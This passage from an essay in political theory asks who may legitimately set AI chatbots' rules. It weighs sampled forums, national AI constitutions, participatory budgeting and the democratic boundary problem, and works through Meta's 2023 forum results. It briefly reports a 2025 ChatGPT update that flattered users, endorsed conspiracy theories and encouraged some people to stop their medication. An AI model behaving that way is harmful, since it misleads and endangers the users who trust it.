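Consulting a sample does not fill this gap. Abiri describes Anthropic's experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped define an alternative set of principles, but he still regards the constitution as a product of the company's internal process. He cites the legal scholar Robert Post, who compares an AI system's decisions to those of a jury that polls the community instead of judging for itself whether an act was reasonable. The comparison also fits a company that copies a forum's percentages into its rulebook. The participants have given their opinions, the company says it is following them, and nobody takes responsibility for the rule.

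*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, to show the limits of good procedure. The board's reasoned opinions can make Meta's use of its power over public debate less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta having that power. The same holds for a forum. Meta could recruit a perfect sample, give it balanced briefings and follow its conclusions exactly. This would improve how Meta makes rules for Brazilians, but it would not justify Meta making them.

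Abiri proposes that each country write its own constitution for AI. It would first educate the public, then collect proposals and concerns, for example through hearings and citizens' assemblies. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would draft the text in private. The public would then debate the draft, and a referendum or an elected body would ratify it. Developers of the largest models would have to train them on the ratified text, and "AI courts" would build up case law showing what its principles mean in practice. Forums would help shape the text, but its authority would come from ratification.

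### Integration, familiarity and contestation

In the later paper, Abiri reduces this to three principles that countries can adapt. The first, *integration*, is that governments should have AI rules made by institutions that people already accept as entitled to make rules. For a public agency's own AI systems, this means statutes or formal agency rules. For private developers, it could mean an industry code supervised by a regulator. Abiri allows sampled forums to contribute to this process, provided that their membership is credible, their materials are public, and the institution that receives their proposals must either adopt them or justify departing from them. A Kenyan regulator would then set the rule on chatbot romance for the user in Kenya, perhaps after convening a Kenyan forum.

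*Familiarity* concerns whether people can find their way around the rules. Abiri wants plain-language rulebooks, a record of what has changed and why, and a single public register, all in forms people in that country already know how to use. The Kenyan user should be able to predict what the chatbot will refuse.

*Contestation* means having a decision properly reconsidered. If the chatbot's developer suspended her account for breaking the rule, she should have an easy way to appeal, a published deadline for the answer and an impartial reviewer with access to the relevant records. The first appeal could be internal, but she should then be able to take the case to a regulator or tribunal. The reviewer should be able to remedy a wrong decision, and appeals should inform later versions of the rule.

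Abiri and Lafont would disagree about Frazier's proposed citizens' council on federal AI contracts. The council would be part of federal procurement, which Americans already recognise as the government's business, so it comes close to satisfying the principle of integration. But it would give a sampled forum the power to decide, and citizens outside the forum could not remove its members. Lafont's objection would be weaker than usual, since voters could still elect a Congress that abolished the council.

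Abiri's principles do not aim to provide a theory of rightful authority. His later paper uses legitimacy in the sociological sense. His earlier article also called for normative legitimacy, but it followed the political theorist David Beetham in defining this as an authority's conformity to the beliefs and values of those it governs, so it too depends on what people believe.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that in China, legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. But a censor does not gain a right to censor by publishing clear rules and winning acceptance for them. Abiri does not offer such regimes as a model, and he warns that legitimacy built on form alone is fragile. He gives good reason to expect that people will resist rules with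 no recognised author. But the conclusion that a forum cannot authorize such rules also requires the premise that only a political community's own institutions can make a rule rightful, which supporters of a world assembly deny.

### Legislatures, autocracies and the wait for a law

Defenders of forums can reply that the mandate objection also applies to legislatures. About 450 million people live in the European Union, roughly one in eighteen of the world's population. If the EU requires a change to a chatbot and the developer finds it cheaper to make the change everywhere, a Kenyan user gets a rule from politicians she did not elect and cannot remove. The European Parliament has no more of a mandate from her than a sampled forum does, and unlike the forum, it includes no one like her.

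This defeats the idea that an elected legislature can authorize a rule for the whole world, but it does not give the forum that authority. The EU also claims less than a global forum would, because its law governs what companies do in the European market. The developer decides to apply the change in Kenya, and Kenya's parliament remains free to require something else. Abiri suggests that national or local bodies could write a base set of rules to which each place adds its own. In his earlier article, however, he conceded that companies may be reluctant to adapt their models to each country and that smaller or poorer states may be unable to enforce their requirements. He left both problems unsolved. The defender's complaint is therefore fair, because in practice the Kenyan user may have no better protection from her own parliament than from a forum.

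The reply about undemocratic states weakens Abiri's position more than Lafont's. Under Abiri's first principle, rule-makers should work through the institutions that people recognise. In a country without free elections, people may recognise the ministries that censor the press. His more demanding idea of public authorship would rule out such ministries, but would leave no recognised institution there to authorize the rules. For that country's citizens, a well-run forum abroad or online may offer the only chance to have their considered views heard, which is part of the appeal of the global assembly that Dryzek and colleagues proposed. Lafont's concern about weakening democratic control hardly applies, since these citizens have little of it. But the lack of a legitimate government does not give a forum the authority of one. The forum would be good evidence of what those citizens want, and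 they or their supporters could use it to challenge the government's rules, as in Lafont's contestatory use.

The most practical reply is that legislatures may take years to pass a law on how chatbots behave, and somebody has to set the rules in the meantime. If the critics persuade a company not to be bound by a forum, the decision stays with its staff. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, place company-led consultation just one step above ordinary customer feedback on a four-step ladder of public involvement in AI, because the company keeps control of how its models behave. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part without giving them any real power. This supports the defenders, because it is a reason to give forums more power over the company.

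The reply succeeds as an argument about what a company should do this year. Under suitable conditions, a forum that can bind the company is better than one it can ignore, and neither Lafont nor Abiri gives a good reason to prefer the staff's unaided judgment. The critics' position does not require anyone to wait, either. Users can begin contesting rules with a forum's help at once, and a developer can publish a readable rulebook and set up independent appeals without any new law. Only integration needs a government to act. Until one does, a company could adopt a forum's conclusion as a provisional rule, say openly that the rule is its own responsibility, and commit to giving way when a legislature with authority over its users decides otherwise.

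## The case that sampled forums narrow what may be disputed

When a company adopts a forum's conclusion, even as a provisional rule, the rule becomes somewhat harder for critics to dispute, because they now appear to disagree with the public and not just the company. A third group of critics thinks sampled forums do harm in this way even when the sample is fair and the members reach a sensible view. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects that a forum's result can hide a conflict that people ought to keep contesting. Carole Pateman and Iris Marion Young object that consulting a few people leaves power with whoever held it before.

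### How a "we" is formed

Mouffe defends an *agonistic* view of democracy, from the Greek word for a contest, in which lasting conflict is a normal part of democratic life that no amount of good discussion will end. Mouffe (2000), in *The Democratic Paradox*, traces the conflict to two traditions that modern democracies combine. The liberal tradition protects individual rights and regards all human beings as equal. The democratic tradition gives power to a people, whose members are equal as citizens. A people needs a boundary, because nobody can count its votes without knowing who belongs to it, and any boundary leaves someone outside.

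Mouffe takes this point from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. She agrees with him that there can be no democracy of all mankind, because "humanity" has no boundary and is not a political body. She argues that people who exchanged national citizenship for world citizenship might still be able to defend their rights before an international court, but would lose the power to make law. But she rejects Schmitt's view that a people must be homogeneous and that its identity is a fact. She thinks political struggle creates that identity and keeps changing it. The line between "us" and "them" therefore reflects who had the power to draw it, and people must remain free to dispute it. Human rights help them do so, because outsiders can appeal to a common humanity when they demand to be included.

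The organisers of a world forum draw such a line when they allocate seats. In a forum of 1,000 people on whether a chatbot may criticise a religion, India and China together would get about 350 seats if seats followed population, but about ten if each of the world's 190 or so countries got the same number. Both methods are defensible, and they could easily produce opposite answers, so somebody has to choose between them. An announcement that "humanity" favours the rule hides this choice. It also makes opponents seem unreasonable, whereas the losers of an election have a recognised right to try again.

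Mouffe mainly criticizes the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls, who in her view believe that fair discussion could lead to an agreement based on reasons alone. She replies that "every consensus exists as a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", where hegemony means a pattern of power that people have come to accept as the natural order. Someone always ends the discussion, which rules out other possibilities. Mouffe thinks that whoever does so should take responsibility for the choice instead of presenting it as what reason requires.

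A deliberative poll is less open to this objection than a citizens' assembly. If an assembly reports only what three-quarters of its members support, its disagreements may go unreported, whereas a poll reports the size of the minority. Mouffe's argument also doesn't show how much any particular exclusion matters. A rule against helping people build bombs excludes would-be bombers, and hardly anyone has reason to resent that use of power. A rule about criticising religion could override the sincere and considered objections of millions of people, so her worry is much stronger there.

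### Questions the members never hear

Young's *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy* (2001), published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young 2014), presents her objection as a dialogue. A deliberative democrat urges people in conflict to reason their way to an agreement, but an activist suspects that such talks favour the powerful. He complains that officials deliberate behind closed doors and that people with time, money and contacts dominate public hearings. The deliberative democrat agrees that this is wrong and wants to open the meetings up. Their disagreement is harder to resolve when everyone affected has a voice but the options under discussion already assume the arrangement that the activist thinks unjust.

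Young's example comes from American welfare policy after 1996, when Congress abolished a sixty-year-old right to public assistance. A county welfare department wants to apply the new law fairly, so it proposes an advisory board and invites an anti-poverty group to join, along with welfare recipients whom the group helps to choose. After some weeks of discussion, the group declines because the board could decide where to put welfare offices and improve how the county ran its childcare support, but could not open more offices or change who qualified for the support or how much money there was. The group thinks people who oppose the law should pressure the state legislature instead.

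The deliberative democrat finds this uncooperative, since somebody will have to carry out the law and might as well do it fairly. But Young wrote that people who think deliberation is the best method even under present inequalities have no satisfactory answer to the activist on this point. She made a similar complaint about Fishkin's forum on national issues, held during the 1996 American election campaign. She thought it seemed to accept the limits on policy that Congress and the major news media assumed.

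The question put to a forum on AI can limit what its members may dispute. Suppose a company asks, "How should AI agents interact with users?" Members might conclude that an agent should identify itself as an AI, ask before it spends money and keep a record of what it does. These are useful rules, but a member who thinks the company should not release agents at all cannot say so in her answers. She can only pick the least bad kind of agent. If 60 of 100 members agree with her, and 90 want agents to ask before spending, the company can truthfully report 90 per cent support for its safeguard, and the results will not show that a majority opposed release.

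"Should this company release agents?" is a different question and requires different evidence, such as whose jobs the agents would replace and whether the company could detect their mistakes in time. Members would also need to know who profits. For example, if shops paid the developer whenever an agent chose their goods, members might want to ban such payments instead of writing rules about how politely agents recommend things. Members would also have to ask who may stop the product, whether a regulator, a court, the users, or only the company itself. Meta's 2025 question about who should decide the rules for wearable devices came close to this last question, but a company can share control of a device's rules without sharing the decision to sell it.

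Someone who rejects Mouffe's view of conflict can still make this objection. Seyla Benhabib, a deliberative theorist whom Mouffe criticises, holds that a rule is valid only if everyone affected would agree to it after a discussion in which everyone may question the assigned topics and the rules of debate. A forum whose members can only rate a fixed list of proposals does not meet this condition.

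A fixed agenda can be reasonable. Jurors do not choose the case they hear, and a forum with no set question could spend all its time deciding what to discuss. But a company that convenes a forum about its own product chooses the question and has a stake in the answer, like a defendant who chooses the charge. A jury's verdict also covers only the charge, so an acquittal for theft is not approval of everything else the defendant does. Likewise, a company misuses a forum if it cites members' views on how agents should behave as public support for releasing those agents.

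### Consultation without a share of power

An open agenda would not satisfy Pateman, who has defended participatory democracy since the 1970s. She holds that people should have a right to share in the decisions that govern their daily lives, including at work. In *Participatory Democracy Revisited*, Pateman (2012) points out that a sponsor chooses the subject of a citizens' jury or assembly, which then disbands and leaves other institutions unchanged. At worst, she argues, citizens' juries become "useful legitimating devices for an already-decided policy". She sets deliberative polls aside as social-science experiments because their participants do not come to a decision. Meta's 2023 forum was a deliberative poll, so it would not even count as one of the cases she criticises.

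British Columbia's citizens' assembly is a difficult case for Pateman. Its 160 members worked for almost a year, and their proposal went to a referendum. She accepts that this sets it apart from other forums, but she thinks it remained cut off from ordinary politics. When the province first voted, just over 40 per cent of the electorate knew nothing about the assembly or the voting system it had proposed, and no major party had endorsed the proposal.

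Her model of shared power is the participatory budget of Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.5 million people. The Workers' Party set it up after winning the city's 1988 elections. Residents can attend open assemblies in the city's 16 regions, where they vote on priorities for public investment and elect delegates. The delegates draw up a list for their region, and a city-wide council, with two members from each region, then divides up the money. Once the mayor has accepted the budget, the council also sets the rules for distributing the next year's money.

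The citizens' debates cover only about a tenth of the city's budget, but a World Bank survey found that almost a fifth of the population had taken part. In Belo Horizonte, another Brazilian city with a similar scheme, the most vulnerable areas contained 34 per cent of the population and received 57 per cent of the scheme's money between 1994 and 2008.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be a permanent council of users with the right to decide something that the developer now decides, such as whether a product is ready for release. Members would need to be able to change how the council works, as Porto Alegre's councillors can. But Porto Alegre had elected a party that favoured sharing power, and the owners of an AI company have much less reason to share theirs. Pateman does not say how to bring about such a change when those in charge resist it. She ends by asking whether rich countries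 still have the political will for it.

Pateman also distinguishes consumers, who need information and sometimes consultation about services that someone else provides, from citizens, who have a right to help decide. A company that asks people how its chatbot should behave is treating them as consumers, even if it listens carefully. Sherry Arnstein, whose 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" Mushkani and colleagues adapted for AI, classed consultation as a form of tokenism.

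### Opposition and complaint

Mouffe wants political opponents to fight one another's ideas while accepting one another's right to defend them. She calls such opponents adversaries, as distinct from enemies, who deny each other that right. In her view, a democracy needs parties that offer real alternatives, because without them people will lose interest in politics or turn to leaders who treat opponents as enemies. On AI, she would presumably prefer an election in which one party promised to ban romantic chatbots and another promised to let adults use them, even if the campaign were angrier than a forum.

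Young's activist uses pickets, boycotts and sit-ins to make the wider public notice an injustice. She concluded that we should support both him and the deliberative democrat, and "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them" (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). The tension is practical, because a group that joins a company's forum lends it some credibility and will find it harder to denounce the result.

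Users can also contest a rule by reporting what it does to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops this method into a formal scheme. One of its main examples is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. But that fault was widespread and made for funny or alarming posts. Reddit threads about long conversations that seemed to draw people into "spiritual delusions" led to no comparable action. Dai and colleagues think this problem was probably harder to fix, but also that individual stories on Reddit made a weaker case than a visible pattern of complaints on Twitter.

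Under their scheme, people affected by a particular AI system would report specific bad experiences, and an administrator would look for patterns as the reports accumulated. When the reports met some condition, such as a high rate of dangerous flattery, the administrator would act, for instance by restoring the previous version of the model. The United States already monitors vaccines in a similar way. Reports to its vaccine system helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the American consumer finance regulator forwards individual complaints to the companies, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from patterns in those complaints.

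Interpreting the patterns takes care because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose Swahili speakers make up 5 per cent of a chatbot's users and send 20 per cent of the reports about wrong medical advice. If they are twice as likely as other users to report an error, they experience about 11 per cent of the errors. That is still more than twice their share of users, but well below their share of reports. The administrator would need other evidence to estimate how readily each group complains.

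The scheme addresses two of the critics' objections to forums. People who report a problem choose the subject themselves, so they can raise something the developer never thought to ask about, or preferred not to. They can also keep objecting for as long as the system is in use. Dai and colleagues base their democratic argument on this second feature, because they hold that the consent of the governed has to continue after a decision and that people must be able to withdraw it. A forum that meets before a product's release and then disbands gives people no way to withdraw their consent.

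The scheme would give them more or less power depending on who runs it. The developer could fix faults quickly, but might define the scheme too narrowly or ignore its findings. An outside body could not change the system, but it could pressure the developer through the press or the courts. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator could not report it if the scheme accepted reports only from users.

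Pateman discusses a similar scheme in Bangalore, where residents filled in report cards on public services. She thinks it a good idea if governments listen, but sees no connection with participatory budgeting. By her standard, a reporting scheme for AI would share power only if people outside the company set the conditions for action and the company had to act when the reports met them.

### Organised interests and open agendas

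Defenders of forums reply that open contest favours people who are rich, organised or loud. The critics' own examples partly support this reply. Young notes that most participants in Oregon's 1990s public consultation on its health programme for people on low incomes were white, middle-class and healthy. In Porto Alegre, poorer citizens did take part in large numbers, and Pateman thinks people are more likely to join in when they can see that taking part affects the outcome. Even there, the very poorest often stayed away because of travel costs and lost earnings.

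AI developers can also afford far more lobbying and advertising than most of their opponents. A lottery for forum seats gives a Kenyan farmer the same chance as a lobbyist. Young's activist, who sees himself as David fighting Goliath, therefore has good reason to want a sampled forum alongside his protests.

Defenders also argue that a convenor can let a forum set its own agenda. Pateman notes that some citizens' juries have been able to amend their agendas, and *The Possibility of Critical Mini-Publics* argues for forums that are more open, have more power to decide and are under democratic control. In a forum on AI agents, an independent organiser could invite opponents of release to give evidence, let members add proposals and include "do not release this" as an option in every vote. The 60 members who opposed release in the earlier example would then show up in the results. This is a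 good answer to the complaint that the convenor controls the question, and it takes little effort to try.

An open agenda does not fully answer Mouffe, who argues that people can become so used to an arrangement that they stop seeing it as a choice. Members who have only known AI systems owned by private companies may never propose public ownership, even if they are free to. Unions, campaign groups and political parties can help by proposing options that a random sample might miss. An open agenda also does not answer Pateman's objection, since members who voted against release would still be advising a company that could release the product anyway.

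### Final and provisional authority

Mouffe's claim that every "we" excludes someone rules out final authorization, which closes a decision to challenge because it supposedly expresses the will of humanity or the verdict of reason. It does not rule out all authorization by forums. Parliaments also act for a people whose boundaries others can dispute, so if the claim meant that no forum could authorize a rule, it would also mean that no parliament could authorize a law. Mouffe does not believe that, since she defends liberal democracy, expects its parties to compete for power, and regards compromises as temporary pauses in a conflict.

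A provisional rule could meet her objection if its makers said exactly whose view it reflected, published the dissent and gave opponents a real chance to overturn it. Parliaments do much of this through opposition parties and regular elections. Forums usually do it badly, because they disband and their convenor decides whether to hold another. A company could cite one forum for years without convening a second, and the result would become final in practice even if no one had claimed it was.

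But a rule does not gain authority just by being open to challenge. Mouffe's argument limits how anyone may use authority. The authority must still come from elsewhere, such as a legislature that gives a forum a defined task.

Her position is stricter for a worldwide rule, because she thinks democracy needs a particular people and humanity is not one. Yet she also thinks politics creates peoples, so she cannot rule out that the users of a global AI system might become a people. To do so, they would have to organise across borders, form rival camps and fight over a rulebook they regarded as theirs, which recruiting 1,000 of them for a weekend would not achieve.

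Mouffe's alternative is also hard to apply worldwide. The adversaries she describes share a commitment to liberty and equality and disagree about what these require, but a global AI rule also affects people whose governments allow no opposition. These people may be unable to join a party or picket an office, but they could still report what a chatbot did to them if the scheme protected their identity and kept the reports from their government.

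## Who counts as the public for a rule applied worldwide

Mouffe doubts that humanity can be a people, while supporters of a world assembly think ordinary people from everywhere can at least deliberate together. Recruiters for a forum on a worldwide rule cannot wait for the two sides to agree, because they need a sampling frame, the list or population from which they draw names. A random draw is fair only to the people in that frame. If the frame is a developer's customer list, nobody else has any chance of a seat.

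### A vote cannot decide who may vote

For a rule on whether a chatbot may make pictures of real people without their consent, critics say that people who never use the chatbot should also have a vote, since the pictures may show their faces. The developer could hold a vote on whether to include them, but the result may depend on who takes part. Users voting alone may keep the vote to themselves, while non-users may vote themselves in if everyone takes part. Somebody has to choose between these two electorates, and holding another vote to decide would raise the same question about who votes in it.

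Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, but the group has to exist already. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, quotes his conclusion that the group's membership is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically".

Some theorists have taken this to mean that any choice of group is largely arbitrary. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) describes two responses. Conservatives keep existing states because new borders would be just as arbitrary, while radicals want every boundary to remain open to challenge from the people it shuts out. Miller rejects both, arguing that existing borders deserve no special respect because redrawing them has sometimes let people who could not live under one government form democracies that work.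 Miller also argues that a group that is always disputing its own membership will struggle to make coherent decisions over time.

Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, thinks Whelan gave up too early because he overlooked the difference between democracy as a decision method and democracy as an ideal. A method such as majority voting needs a list of voters before it can start, but we can use the ideal to judge a list wrong without voting on it, just as people could see that an all-male electorate was unjust before women had the vote. If Arrhenius is right, argument can end the regress of voting on who may vote. But the arguments about who should decide the rules for a global chatbot point to at least four different publics.

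### The people who use it

The simplest answer is that the public is the chatbot's users. They accepted the developer's terms, and most of the chatbot's rules govern what it will do for them. Meta leaned this way when it picked the countries for its 2023 forum, choosing four that Chang and colleagues describe as having a large number of Meta users. Within each country, however, YouGov sampled the general adult population, and only about 60 per cent of the participants had used ChatGPT before.

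Including non-users, the other 40 per cent, made a difference to the forum's results. Users and non-users mostly held similar views, but non-users were more cautious where they differed, and the gap was widest in the United States. Support for letting people who have been informed use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among American users than among American non-users. Before discussion, 37 per cent of the American sample supported this. If the gap was 25 points, about 47 per cent of users and 22 per cent of non-users were in favour, so a forum of users alone would have been almost evenly split.

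The forum also turned some of its non-users into users. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys.

One problem with letting users decide is that the existing rules help determine who the users are. Someone who avoids a chatbot because it flatters people or keeps their conversations would have no say over the rule she objects to. Those who remain are likely to mind the rule less, so a vote among them will tend to confirm it. The developer also affects who gets a vote when it decides where to sell the product and at what price.

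The chatbot also affects people who never use it. A schoolteacher in Kenya may find that a stranger has used it to make humiliating pictures of her. A novelist may find imitations of her books on sale, and a translator may lose his clients to it. None of them has a claim as a user. Nor does anyone in a country where the developer does not offer the chatbot, although pictures made with it can circulate there too.

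The developer can easily sample its users because it holds the list of accounts, but anyone else would find that sample hard to check. Accounts also may not match people, since one person may have three and a family may share one. An independent organiser would do better to interview a sample of the general population and ask who uses the chatbot. If one adult in ten does, finding 400 users takes about 4,000 interviews.

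### Citizens, country by country

A second approach treats the citizens of each state as the public, as politics already does. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the state should bound the demos and rejects a global one. Her reasons are that states secure the rights democracy needs to work, are the main place where people feel enough solidarity to take part, and connect representatives clearly to the people they represent.

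Miller reaches a similar view from political equality, which he thinks requires that members have a roughly equal chance of influencing what happens, as well as a vote. The minority usually gets nothing on a single question, but over a long series of questions its members can expect to win sometimes, provided that the same majority does not win every time. So he favours groups with a stable membership and overlapping interests, which decide many things together. Solidarity also helps, since people who feel it will put up with laws they dislike and hesitate to impose divisive ones on others.

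A one-off world forum faces two objections even if its sample is perfect. Someone in the minority on chatbot romance has no later decision that might go her way, because the forum does not meet again. She may also have nothing in common with the majority except that they use the same product.

The state-by-state answer does not fully work when a developer, rather than a state, sets the rule. Each country's citizens can decide what may happen in their country, but if the developer has one rule for everywhere, somebody still has to combine the national answers. This approach also leaves out people without a democratic state, and refugees and long-term foreign residents who have no vote where they live. If organisers include only countries where the chatbot is on sale, they also exclude citizens of all other countries.

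A forum that sampled 400 people from each of the world's 190 or so countries would need 76,000 participants, almost fifty times as many as Meta's. Cutting each national sample to 100 would still take 19,000 people and would double each country's margin of error.

### Everyone the rule subjects

The political scientist Robert Dahl stated an early version of the all-subjected principle in 1989, writing that the demos should include all adults subject to an association's binding decisions. The political theorist Abizadeh used a version of the principle to argue that foreigners have a right to a say in how a state controls its borders.

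His argument starts from personal autonomy, the ideal of people having some control over their own lives. Coercion always damages autonomy because it subjects one person to another's will, even when it leaves her with good options. On the democratic view, a state must therefore justify its coercion to the people it coerces, through a process in which they can take part as free equals. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with guards, fences and deportation, so the state must justify them to foreigners too. Either foreigners must share control of the border regime, or some wider democratic institution must delegate that control to the state.

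Abizadeh argues that the demos is "in principle unbounded". Most democratic theorists would object that a demos must have limits, but he considers this assumption incoherent. Whelan had shown that no democratic procedure can draw the limits, and Abizadeh adds that drawing them exercises power over the people left outside. In his view, separate states can still be legitimate, but they need a justification addressed to everyone.

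Abizadeh also distinguishes two standards that people often confuse when they discuss AI rules. A liberal may be satisfied if a rule *could* be justified to everyone it governs, while a democrat wants those people to actually take part in justifying it. An enlightened autocrat's excellent laws would therefore satisfy only the liberal. Hypothetical consent also fails the democratic standard, because the people governed haven't taken part. Abizadeh leaves open what form participation should take, and allows that it may work through representatives.

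David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that the right boundaries depend on the kind of democracy one wants, and later denied, in a reply to Abizadeh, that immigration controls are coercive. He regards turning someone away as prevention, not coercion, because it closes one option to her and leaves her to choose among the rest. Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) defended his view against Miller's objections on legitimacy, coercion and autonomy. In his 2020 article, Miller accepts that subjection can create a right to take part, but only when it really shapes a person's life. Robert Goodin had pointed out that states now make it a crime to plan terrorism or traffic drugs anywhere in the world, so on the all-subjected principle almost everybody might have a claim to vote in the United States. Miller answers that a law most foreigners have never heard of,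 against things they will never do, does not subject them in the sense that matters.

When a chatbot refuses to play a user's lover, it closes one option. The developer has no police, its heaviest penalty is to close an account, and the user can go to a competitor. On Miller's account hardly anyone is subject to such a rule. On Abizadeh's it is doubtful whether even users are, since his argument concerns the state's use of force and threats. Both would probably think differently about a person who has to get past an AI system to claim a benefit, apply for a job or see a doctor. She can't switch to a competitor, but the welfare office or the employer subjects her to the system, whose rules somebody else wrote.

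Under a principle that counts only the people a rule binds, the Kenyan schoolteacher would be left out. The rule on pictures limits what the chatbot may make but requires nothing of her, even though it may ruin her year. Miller thinks the principle can be too narrow in this way. If a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint the buildings on his street, he thinks he should be able to speak at its meetings, although it cannot force him to do anything. Many of the effects that a chatbot's rules have on non-users are similar, because the rules change the surroundings those people have to live in.

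Nobody has a list of the people subject to an AI system's rules in the demanding sense, so organisers would have to find them by screening the population. If one adult in twenty had to deal with the system to get something essential, recruiting 400 participants would take about 8,000 interviews. Those 400 would include people who had never opened the chatbot themselves and leave out most people who use it for fun.

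### Everyone the rule affects

Under the all-affected principle, the schoolteacher would again count as part of the public, because her interests are at stake. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life, because otherwise I am at the mercy of forces I can't control. The usual example is a nuclear power station that a government builds just inside its border, where an accident would harm people in the neighbouring country. Archon Fung has extended the principle beyond states to other organisations whose actions regularly or deeply affect people, which would include an AI developer.

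Mushkani and colleagues make this claim about AI, proposing a "Right to AI" for every individual and community that AI systems affect. This would be a power to help set a system's goals and acceptable risks, not just a right to an explanation or an appeal. One of their reasons is that people collectively produce the data that developers use to train the systems. That reason would give the novelist a claim even if no reader ever bought an imitation of her work, but it would give a much weaker claim to people who have written little or nothing online, many of whom are poor.

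In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin argued that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then virtually everyone in the world is entitled to a say in virtually everything. Suppose a forum is to decide whether AI systems may make pictures of real people. Permitting them affects anyone who might appear in one, and forbidding them affects satirists and their audiences. Nobody can say which group is affected until the forum has decided, and its decision depends on who is in it. The organisers therefore have to sample from everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This includes decisions on every other question the forum could have been given, such as whether to allow AI pictures at all.

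Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, explain that anyone who wants a narrower version must decide whether any interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a person must be actually, probably or possibly affected. To apply the "probably affected" test to an unreleased product, somebody would have to estimate the probabilities, and the developer knows most about the product. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one, but argues that under this reading the principle cannot do its original job of drawing boundaries.

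It is also far from obvious, according to the same paper, why people with unequal interests should have equal rights to participate. A rule on imitating living writers could cost a novelist her income and make no noticeable difference to a dentist, yet each would have one vote. Giving the novelist more votes would require someone to measure each person's stake, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

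Miller doubts that having an interest at stake gives a person a right to decide. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but they don't sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to fair consideration, and the same is often true of other affected people. A fraudster loses income when a chatbot refuses to write his emails, but this gives him no claim to help make the rule. Miller's point is weaker for the schoolteacher. A candidate whom the committee ignores can usually complain to someone, because the committee has broken its own rules, whereas a developer that ignores a stranger in Kenya has often broken no rule. If no one can be relied on to consider the schoolteacher's interests, a seat in the forum may be her best protection.

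A forum representing everyone affected would need a random sample of the world's adults, including those in countries where the chatbot is not available. A thousand people would be enough to estimate their overall opinion, but could easily include no one from a group as small as the translators and illustrators whose work the system replaces. Reserving places for them would require organisers to decide whose stake is large enough to deserve one, a decision that a worldwide sample was supposed to avoid.

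### One result and several verdicts

The choice of public matters more when support varies between countries, as it did for one of the more divisive proposals in Meta's 2023 forum. The proposal was that users, whether or not they have been informed, should be allowed to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". After deliberation, 63.7 per cent supported it and 22.7 per cent opposed it in Brazil, compared with 47.3 and 32.4 per cent in Germany, 47.5 and 30.8 in Spain, and 41.8 and 37.4 in the United States. The rest placed themselves in the middle or did not know.

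Suppose Meta had promised to adopt the proposal in all four countries if the forum approved it. Whether the forum had approved it would depend on how Meta counted.

| Counting rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More supporters than opponents in each country | Passes in all four |
| A majority in each country | Fails, because only Brazil has one |
| Average of the four countries, each counting equally | About 50.1 per cent, so it just passes |
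| All 1,545 participants in one pool | About 49.5 per cent, so it just fails |
| Average weighted by each country's population | About 49.7 per cent, so it just fails |
| Three-quarters support, as many citizens' assemblies require | Fails in all four |

This author, not Stanford, calculated the averages. The pooled average weights each country by its number of participants (336 Brazilians, 402 Germans, 414 Spaniards and 393 Americans), so Brazil has the least influence. Eight more supporters among the 1,545 participants would have produced a majority.

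None of this shows what people in the four countries prefer. Each average has a margin of error of at least 2.5 points, so 50.1 and 49.5 can't be distinguished from each other or from an even split. Among the 393 Americans sampled, supporters led opponents by 4.4 points, which is also too small a lead to be sure of. If the event was four independent deliberations, as Chang and colleagues say, there is no joint verdict to calculate. But a company that applies a single rule worldwide needs a joint verdict and will use some method to reach one, whether or not it discloses the method.

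Larger samples would narrow the margins of error but would not settle which row of the table to use. Someone has to decide whether to weight countries equally or by population, as when allocating seats in a world forum. Someone also has to decide whether to compare supporters with opponents, which ignores the undecided, or to require a majority, which in effect counts them as opponents. The rules must also specify what happens when a proposal fails. In the pooled sample, about 31 per cent opposed giving users this freedom, so a proposal to take it away would probably have failed too, leaving the company's existing practice in place.

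The choice of countries made more difference than any of the weights. Without Brazil, the average of the other three is 45.5 per cent. With a fifth country that answered as Brazil did, the average would be 52.8 per cent. Meta selected the countries, and the proposals participants discussed did not cover how to combine the results. The counting rule has to be set before the vote, and no forum chose it. A forum could have been asked to choose, but its members would have needed a rule for counting that vote too, and small and large countries would probably disagree on questions such as whether each country should have equal weight.

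Organisers can find out when the choice of weighting matters. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest figures it combines. The lowest figure for keeping chatbots to friendly companionship was 72.8 per cent, so no way of weighting these four countries could have brought support below that. Organisers could publish each result under several counting rules, and separately for users and non-users, and treat a result as settled only if it comes out the same way every time. This would stop a company from picking whichever total suits it and calling that the public's view, but it would not help with countries nobody sampled, where opinion might be quite different.

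### One rule or many

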